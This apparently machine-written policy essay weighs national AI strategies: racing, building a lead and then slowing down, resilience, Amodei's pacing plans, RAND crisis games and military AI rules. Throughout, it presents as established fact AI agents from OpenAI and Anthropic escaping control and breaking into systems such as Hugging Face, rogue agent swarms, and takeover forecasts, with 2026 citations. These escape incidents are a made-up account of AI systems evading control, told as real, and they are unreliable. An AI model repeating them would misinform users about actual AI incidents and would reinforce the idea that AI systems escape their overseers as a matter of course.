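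Two governments can race even when both think the danger is too great. Suppose each estimates c at 20 but sees only a 50% chance that the other is worried enough to be careful. Caution requires 60% confidence, so both race and get 50 instead of 70. Both would be careful if each had convincing evidence that the other was that worried. They would also be careful if each estimated c at 30, because caution would then require only 40% confidence.

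## Choosing a national strategy

A government has to choose a strategy while these estimates are uncertain, so it needs to know how each strategy would fail if one of the estimates is wrong. The main American proposals are to race as fast as possible, to build a lead and then slow down, or to become resilient enough to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. A government could combine some of these with threats of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or with negotiated limits.

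### An all-out race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

The Trump administration chose a more commercial strategy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves development to private companies, while the government removes regulations, speeds up permits for data centres and promotes American AI abroad. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), finds that the plan is based on the expectation that national advantage will come from developing and deploying AI quickly. The plan also supports research on controlling AI and government tests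 of frontier models for national security risks. But it doesn't require companies to wait for the results, so in practice it is a strategy of racing.

Racing makes most sense to a government that thinks coming second would be ruinous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In the worked RAND example, that belief lowers the value of coming second from 40 to zero. This raises the threshold for caution from 12 to 20, even though the danger is unchanged.

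A single national project would end the race between American companies, and the government could guard it more easily than several separate ones. But it would also make clear to China that the United States intended to build advanced AI first, and it would give saboteurs one obvious target. If development stays commercial, American companies will keep racing one another. In Armstrong's model, a developer's precautions depend on its lead over its nearest competitor, which may well be another American company. If OpenAI is two weeks ahead of Anthropic and six months ahead of China, it has two weeks for precautions. Companies can use a national lead for safety only if they slow down together.

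### The arithmetic of slowing down

A leader can treat its lead as time to spend on safety. Suppose it is six months ahead and drops to half speed, while its rival keeps its usual pace. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month, so the rival catches up after 12 months. In general,

months until the rival catches up = lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed),

where a speed of 1 is the rival's usual pace. With a six-month lead, the formula gives:

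| Leader's speed | What the rival does | Rival catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Keeps its usual pace | 12 months |
| 3/4 | Keeps its usual pace | 24 months |
| 1/2 | Speeds up by a quarter | 8 months |
| 1/2 | Steals the leader's newest model after four months | 4 months |
| 1/2 | Slows to 3/4 because it has less to copy | 24 months |
| 1/2 | Slows to 1/2 | Never |

The row on theft assumes that the rival has the chips to run the stolen model and the skill to build on it.

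A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't provide more time for safety. If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed, it takes 12 months to make six months of ordinary progress before the rival catches up, which gives its safety researchers six extra months. At three-quarters speed, it takes 24 months to make 18 months of progress, and the researchers again gain six. As long as the rival keeps its usual pace, the extra time can't exceed the lead. If the rival slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, a leader at half speed gains 12 months.

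The leader also has to decide when to use its lead to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time is most valuable late in the process, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. A leader that slows down too early may have no lead left by then. But a leader that waits too long may recognise the danger only after it should have slowed down, and theft could erase its lead in the meantime.

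### Amodei's plan

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. Epoch's index does not show the acceleration he describes, but it leaves out unreleased models, which only insiders like him can see.

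He would let companies keep training models, but wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

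His plan has three steps:

1. Evaluators from outside organisations work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at some banks. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Such an agreement could break competition law, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express.
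3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China he proposes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Puel is right to call its unilateral measures modest, because evaluators do not slow development by themselves. Evaluators are useful because they let each company check whether the others are keeping a promise to slow down.

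Amodei wants a lead of a year or two, which is longer than the present lead of roughly four to eight months. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic had already urged policymakers to tighten controls on advanced chips, disrupt distillation and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies, so that democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028. The company thought this lead could be 12 to 24 months, according to the blog gu-log (2026), and that Chinese labs were weakening the existing controls by smuggling chips and using data centres overseas.

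A lead of 12 to 24 months would cover the extra time, but it would come too late for the danger Amodei worries about most. He forecasts that a swarm could be able to take over the internet by September 2027 at the latest. Before then, the extra time would have to come from the current lead or from China slowing down.

Chip controls can't protect the lead if a rival steals the models. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and distillation. A company that slows down without that protection could spend months making a model safe while a thief runs an unsafe copy.

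### Asking the government to set the pace

Amodei was also among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" at the end of July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that chief scientists and company co-founders also signed, and that critics accused the signatories of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would protect their own companies.

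Critics also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Competition is a partial answer, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to another. But a company can admit outside evaluators without falling far behind, and Anthropic didn't commit to that until September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains if every company keeps its current position, so the government needs its own reasons for choosing a pace.

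A government also needs a rule it can enforce. The AI Futures Project proposes several. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. They could still prepare training data for later, so this would be a stopgap.

A longer-lasting version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of nearly all the work they count as safety research. A company would then gain little by disguising capability work as safety work, because its competitors could read it. But Chinese developers could read it too, so any disguised capability work would help them catch up.

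These shares would probably use up the American lead. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab could match a Chinese one using 29% of its own computing power. AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so the lab would have the equivalent of 10% for capabilities. If research speed depends on computing power as in Parrack's estimate, the American lab would move a little under 60% as fast as the Chinese one, and a six-month lead would last about 14 months. It would last longer if the Chinese lab slowed down because it lacked models to copy.

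Another rule would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow companies only to the extent that AI speeds up research, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to judge which of an AI system's tasks count as AI research.

AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating the risk each company creates. In its illustration, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a limit of roughly 1% a month could reduce that to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a longer slowdown would need a lower monthly limit. By comparison, the American aviation regulator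 allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risk precisely enough to enforce such a limit, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

Even the simpler rules need some measure of progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. AI Futures Project suggests using something like Epoch's index, with some private tests added, and letting auditors see results for unreleased models. mtslive's *America First* also proposes measuring how much of each foreign release builds on what American companies have made public. If the share is large, the United States could slow down alone for longer.

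### Objections from China

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry responded to American accusations of distillation by calling the practice common among AI companies and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked how Beijing would view cooperation on safety if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

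State media also questioned Amodei's motives, and China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". On Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer argued that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If Schaefer and Salib are right, explaining the danger better would not be enough to win China over, because China objects to the terms themselves.

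The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article compares his plan with the "Subversion" outcome in the moratorium preprint, where the leader pauses and the follower races. In that model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't make it stop.

This is a good criticism of chip controls as a way to make China cautious, but the controls could still make an American pause safer. In the earlier example, a pausing leader had a 62% chance of winning against a racing follower. If chip controls made the leader's advantage 50% larger, that chance would rise to about 82%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from about 6% to 3%, because the careful state would win more often. But the follower would still race, and the model leaves out sabotage and war, which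 chip controls might make more likely. A government that relies on chip controls should therefore also expect to need better defences.

### The White House accord and after

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

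Such controls could expose a company that breaks its own safety rules. But they don't give the company more time to follow those rules, and a company that drops out faces no legal penalty. During Xi's visit to Washington a few days before the accord, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Since the accord, Trump has added only the vague "joint guardrails" of November. He still opposes a general slowdown, so the strategy remains a race with some voluntary checks.

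In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress go further by passing a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already started working with. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to keep export controls on China.

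Amodei also defends Anthropic's position at the front. He argues that if a leading company shows that careful development can succeed, others will copy it to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and draws others into that race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. His argument is therefore a weak reason for Anthropic to keep extending its lead. A law binding every frontier company would make Anthropic's example less important, because competitors would have to follow the rules anyway.

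### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put avoiding a strategic disaster first and keep as many options as possible for a world with advanced AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their model is the Cold War, when making nuclear forces harder to destroy helped stabilise the rivalry. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack, absorbing it and still responding, has less need to fire at the first warning.

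They would make the American AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. For example, if sabotaging a data centre stopped a project for six months, a rival six months behind could catch up with one successful attack. If the project could move elsewhere within three weeks, the rival would need about nine attacks, and would probably give up or get caught first.

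Resilience can also make racing less attractive. A country that is confident it could live safely with a rival's AGI has less to lose by coming second. If this confidence raises the value of coming second in the RAND example from 40 to 60, the threshold for caution falls from 12 to 8. At a shared danger of 10, the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game. But both countries would need this confidence. If China still valued coming second at 40, it would race, and in the basic model the United States would race too.

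Frelinger and Mueller's strategy conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which works only if each side can disable the other's projects. If American data centres can recover from sabotage, China has less reason to attack them but also less power to stop a bid for domination. If the Chinese government were frightened enough, it might then consider a heavier attack. The strategy therefore needs a way to convince rivals that the protected projects don't threaten their survival.

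The strategy's main weakness is that it does not change the pace of AI development. Better-protected data centres would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping, and new defences could come too late if a rival's AI improves quickly. The strategy works best if conflict between states is the greatest danger and development is slow enough for defences to keep up.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

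Jackson applies resilience to a longer contest, comparing the race to build AGI first to a sprint and the accumulation of benefits afterwards to a marathon. Countries in the marathon would compete on net benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He expects damaging incidents to be common, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. In a survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

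In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up starts later but bears 5% lower costs than the winner, and eventually overtakes it. He presents this as notional graphs. To put numbers on it, suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country and the winner starts one year earlier:

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | Runner-up is ahead overall |
|---|---|---|---|
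| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 81 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 3 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |

The small edge matters so much in the last two rows because the costs almost equal the benefits. Jackson chose similar conditions for his graphs. If accidents cancel out only a fifth of the benefits, a year's head start is worth far more than a 5% reduction in costs. His argument is therefore strongest if AI incidents become frequent and expensive, but the disclosed incidents of 2026 don't yet show costs on that scale.

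He also points out that the winner may have huge debts from development, while countries that start later can learn from its mistakes. This fits the historical evidence that a country can gain more by using a technology well than by inventing it. But the argument assumes that the winner allows a long competition to continue. If the first AGI could disable every rival, suffering less harm from accidents would not help the runner-up.

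Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which spread when nobody catches them early. Under his approach, a hospital might keep paper procedures and an isolated backup so that it can continue treating patients if an agent disrupts the main records system. Power companies, local governments and individuals can prepare in similar ways without waiting for national AI policy. He focuses more on how people deploy AI than on how developers build it, so these measures would do more to limit the harm from an escaped agent than to prevent its escape.

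He finds that both the American Action Plan and China's plans treat risk management as something to add to AI development rather than as a source of national strength. This may be a missed opportunity for both, because a country that handles accidents better can safely adopt AI in more places.

### Comparing the strategies

The table sets out what each strategy would do and the conditions under which it would fail.

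| Strategy | Advantage | Control of agents | Stability | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | Largest if the first AGI is decisive | Leaves the least time for testing and repair | Gives rivals the strongest reason for sabotage | Agents escape control, or rivals catch up or attack before the winner can use its lead |
| Build a lead, then slow down | Spends part of the lead | Adds up to the length of the lead, or more if rivals slow too | A slower pace may reassure rivals, but tighter chip controls may provoke them | A rival steals the models or no longer needs to copy, or the leader slows too late |
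| AGI Rideout | Protects existing strength without trying to come first | Limits some damage but adds no time | Makes attacks less rewarding | AI improves faster than defences, or the disaster begins in the country's own labs |
| Resilience as competition | Builds up over years if incidents are costly | Contains incidents more than it prevents them | Gives rivals little reason to attack | The first AGI ends the competition, or one disaster is too large to recover from |

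A government that expects the first AGI to be decisive will find both kinds of resilience inadequate, but it also has to take seriously the danger of losing control of such a powerful system. Building a lead and then slowing down is therefore more sensible than racing to the end, provided the lead is long enough. If the main danger is a clumsy or frightened rival, Rideout helps the country more than extending its lead by a few months. If AI proves useful but prone to accidents, Jackson's approach has the clearest advantage.

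The strategies also share some measures. Protecting model weights preserves a racer's advantage and makes a slowdown last longer. Repairing critical software limits the damage from attacks by foreign states or escaped agents. Neither measure requires a rival's consent, so a government that hasn't settled on a strategy can start with them. But it should not treat them as a substitute for slowing down if its own agents are becoming harder to control.

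The government also has to plan a slowdown before it needs one. With a six-month lead, eight months at half speed would provide four months for testing and repair and leave a two-month lead. Officials would have to agree on what triggers the slowdown, such as an agent's escape from a strengthened test environment, and make every frontier company slow down at the same time. If officials start negotiating only after an escape, the companies can keep training during the talks.

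## Testing the choice in crisis exercises

Officials who have agreed on a trigger for slowing down may still hesitate in a real crisis, when reports conflict and they have only hours to decide. RAND has simulated such crises in its "Day After AGI" series of exercises. A 2026 survey also asked national security professionals how they would balance speed against safety.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise format in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each participant represents the interests of one office, without imitating its current holder. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a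 world otherwise much like the present. The group questions the expert, discusses options and recommends a course of action to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the group advises the president again.

RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per two-hour session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

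Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for Congress or the White House to settle everything beforehand. They therefore use the exercises to look for what participants needed to know, which tools they lacked and which plans they wished someone had written, rather than to count votes for speed or caution.

### If China may get there first

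*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the six times RAND ran the scenario. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claimed to have crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

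Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. A Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year doesn't show that China can do it, and a company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate. Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a chance to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

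Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage were more willing to risk instability. The aggressive response they wanted would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

This is what the worked RAND model would predict, since a country that places more value on coming first will accept more danger to do so. But the exercise can't show that the belief caused the choice. Someone who already wants to confront China may be more inclined to believe in a decisive first-mover advantage. RAND could test whether the belief affects the choice by telling half the groups that the lead will last for years and the other half that China will catch up in six months.

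How much time the participants thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI. A group that agrees to act "when someone reaches AGI" may therefore discover, once a company announces that it has done so, that its members had different events in mind.

### If nobody knows who attacked

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, investigators confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

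In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

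The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for help with a rogue agent. Participants also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. A slow investigation could therefore make a confrontation with China more likely, even if China had nothing to do with the attack.

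All four groups wanted to strike back once they knew rogue agents were responsible, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can also damage a country's own electronics. In every session, some participants also argued for developing AI defences faster. An attack by rogue AI can therefore create pressure to build more AI, and people would have to test the new defences in a hurry.

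In Two Moonshots, China is a competitor, and the main question is how far to go to stay ahead of it. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, China has the same problem as the United States, and all four groups considered its cooperation vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. A government that had followed the more aggressive advice in the first exercise would probably have a harder time getting that cooperation.

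The two exercises also leave the choice between speed and caution partly untested. In Two Moonshots, officials respond to a possible loss of the lead, while Robot Insurgency begins after control has failed. Neither exercise requires them to set the pace of AI development beforehand, when both dangers are still uncertain.

### What national security professionals think

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did ask about that choice in a survey of over 70 questions on timelines, risks, military uses and policy. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

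When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The difference between the safety and speed groups is only three or four people. However, 12% strongly prioritised safety, compared with 2% who strongly prioritised speed. Only 10% would prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

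The main forecasts were:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median 2032, with 80% expecting it by 2035 |
| When will AI significantly surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038, though 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |

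Most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe below 10%, so the 33% figure isn't a typical respondent's estimate of that risk. Many of them must expect some losses of control to be survivable. Respondents may also have interpreted the question in different ways. On a loose reading, AI was operating outside human control when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

Few respondents could have had that attack in mind, because the survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins later in July. If surveyed today, respondents might give higher estimates of the danger, or be more confident that companies can contain it.

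Fifty-six people gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the risk they would accept in return for leadership in AI. Of these, 61%, or about 34 people, estimated the risk at or above their limit. About 25 of them put it above the limit, and the other nine put both in the same range. In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, attribute this view to a majority of respondents, but the 34 people are less than a third of the full sample.

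Like the surveys of AI researchers behind the moratorium model's 15% estimate, this one doesn't show how much of the risk comes from racing.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, wants a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has an interest in results that show alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it published findings that don't help the case for a ban, such as the wide preference for a balanced pace. This support matters less than how the institute recruited respondents. It invited 350 people through professional networks and their recommendations, and paid $150 to those who finished. Because 85% already worked on AI's risks or opportunities, the sample probably contains a smaller share of people who think the subject is overblown than the national security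 community as a whole.

### Mistakes the exercises brought out

The most basic problem was that participants lacked plans for decisions they might have to make within hours. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but they didn't know which ones were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors because they had nothing better. They also couldn't estimate how much a shutdown would harm the public.

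Even a good plan could fail if it relied on compromised equipment. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have got into the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate the response. The other three groups apparently made plans without raising this.

Participants also had little independent information about what AI systems could do. In Two Moonshots they couldn't check the company's claim, and in Robot Insurgency they expected to need the AI companies' help to analyse the agents. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence outside the United States. Governments had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Officials who depend on companies for information could easily do too much if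 a company exaggerates its progress, or too little if it plays down an escape.

Concentrating on one danger can leave another unaddressed. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an exercise that the Washington think tank ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two House committees. The members defended American transport during a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations played China. In the second move, the American team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed, and the agent attacked the logistics software and IT companies that the armed forces depended on to move supplies.

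The rules explain part of this result. Each side spread tokens over ten targets, and a side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Suppose both sides had 30 tokens and the defender put three on each target. An attacker who saw this could put six on each of five targets and win all five. Defenders could lose under these rules without making an obvious mistake, though real attackers also look for the weakest point.

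A government that has to choose how fast to develop AI faces the same problem, although the exercise had nothing to do with that choice. Officials may miss an agent that has escaped at home if they watch only China's progress, or a foreign attack that looks like an escape if they watch only their own agents.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, which doesn't require slowing AI down.

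### What small, invited groups can show

The Robot Insurgency groups had 50 participants altogether, of whom 17 were current or former US government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, including 15 junior analysts. Everyone in one group had government experience, but only one of the 12 people in another did. The results therefore reflect what analysts think officials should do at least as much as what officials would do.

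RAND's four sessions cannot show what share of senior officials would choose a given response. People in one room influence one another, so each group is closer to a single observation than to a dozen independent ones. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. Participants do not risk a career or a war, and in the second turn the organisers tell them who the attacker is, whereas a real committee might never be certain.

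Such groups are better at finding gaps. If even one experienced official asks who has the authority to disconnect a power company and nobody can answer, the government has found a problem worth fixing, even without a representative sample. A gap that all four groups noticed, such as the lack of a way to shut down particular systems, deserves more attention than one person's idea, though a danger that nobody mentioned could still be serious.

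The organisers' choice of scenario also affects what participants worry about. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control, so their exercise can't show how likely loss of control is. RAND paid for the research with its own income and gifts from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. RAND says its donors don't influence the findings.

### Planning before the crisis

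The exercises suggest that a government should first prepare steps that make sense whoever the attacker is. Participants proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps also give investigators more time.

Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that a rogue agent caused an attack and a 40% chance that China did. They assign a loss of 100 to cooperating with China if it was the attacker, and a loss of 150 to mobilising against China if it was innocent. The expected loss is then 40 for cooperating immediately and 90 for mobilising immediately. If investigators can identify the attacker in two days, waiting is better than either option as long as the delay causes a loss of less than 40. Isolated data centres and protected communications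 make it more likely that the country can withstand the delay.

A shutdown plan needs an inventory of the systems, agreements with their owners and an estimate of who the shutdown would hurt. Many robots come from foreign manufacturers, so some of those agreements have to be international. Participants suggested building physical switches into machines, because an agent that controls a machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Hospitals, food suppliers and banks also need backups that work while the main systems are off.

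Governments also need their own experts, with access to the companies' models before an emergency. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend expanding the government's AI expertise and access and running more wargames. In the survey, 59% named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. Of the 42 respondents who answered a question about a rogue AI system in cyberspace, none was highly confident that its operators could regain control, and 48% said this would depend entirely on how the operators had built the system.

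A plan for slowing down needs the same preparation. It should specify who checks a company's claim to have built AGI, how long the check may take and what happens to training in the meantime. Otherwise, officials who fear losing the lead will probably argue for skipping the check. The more aggressive participants in Two Moonshots were willing to skip other procedures.

Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again and may give participants some of the tools they lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If groups that can identify the attacker quickly still choose to confront China before doing so, faster attribution won't help much unless the government also changes who makes the decision and when.

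## Deciding when armed forces may use AI agents

Armed forces deciding whether to use AI agents must weigh the risk of losing a battle through delay against the risk that an agent's error will start one. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, focused on the danger of error. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than any possible enemy, but he argues that superiority is not the same as security. He expects American forces to lose control of what they create a number of times.

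Military superiority deters attacks but not accidents, because nobody chooses to have an accident. New military technology is complex and opaque, so it fails in ways its designers didn't foresee, and enemies can sabotage it. It spreads to other countries, some of which spend less on safety. As more systems come into contact, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of systems. Two systems form one pair, while ten form 45. Danzig concludes that pursuing superiority should increase the risk of losing control, though he admits nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

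Software has already contributed to serious military accidents. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain became confused about which console was steering the ship, and it collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of such accidents, describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

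The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before the system takes it. Danzig thinks this offers little benefit, and less as time goes on. He warned that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late (reported in Breaking Defense, *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI*, 2018). People can fail even when they have time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how operators go along with an automated system even when other information contradicts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, human-supervised American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew.

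Danzig recommends planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and helping opponents avoid accidents too. He also wants engineers to design systems from the start so that failures do limited damage and people can recover from them. Computer networks show how expensive it is to add security later. These precautions are sensible, but they don't settle how much delay a commander should accept.

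### Hegseth's case for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The statement is in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself. Hegseth didn't define alignment, so "imperfect alignment" may mean AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or just plans that officials haven't fully agreed on.

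He wants the armed forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. His list of possible "blockers" includes testing, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven leading projects, Agent Network, develops agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI. The public part of the strategy sets no measure for accidents or unauthorised actions.

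The best argument for this approach is that armed forces learn by using a system. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems. This fits the historical evidence that adoption matters more than invention. But Estes also said that most military AI projects stall between prototype and trusted use. Speed alone won't get them past that stage, because trust requires evidence that the system works.

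The 30-day deadline leaves time for testing if developers hand over their models before release. If they don't, and a test takes six weeks, the department must either miss the deadline or deploy the model almost two weeks before the test ends. Hegseth's comparison is also too general, because he applies the same balance to an agent that orders spare parts and one that helps choose targets.

### Rules on testing and human judgment

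The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve every shot. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it is exempt, according to a department summary published by DoD ManTech.

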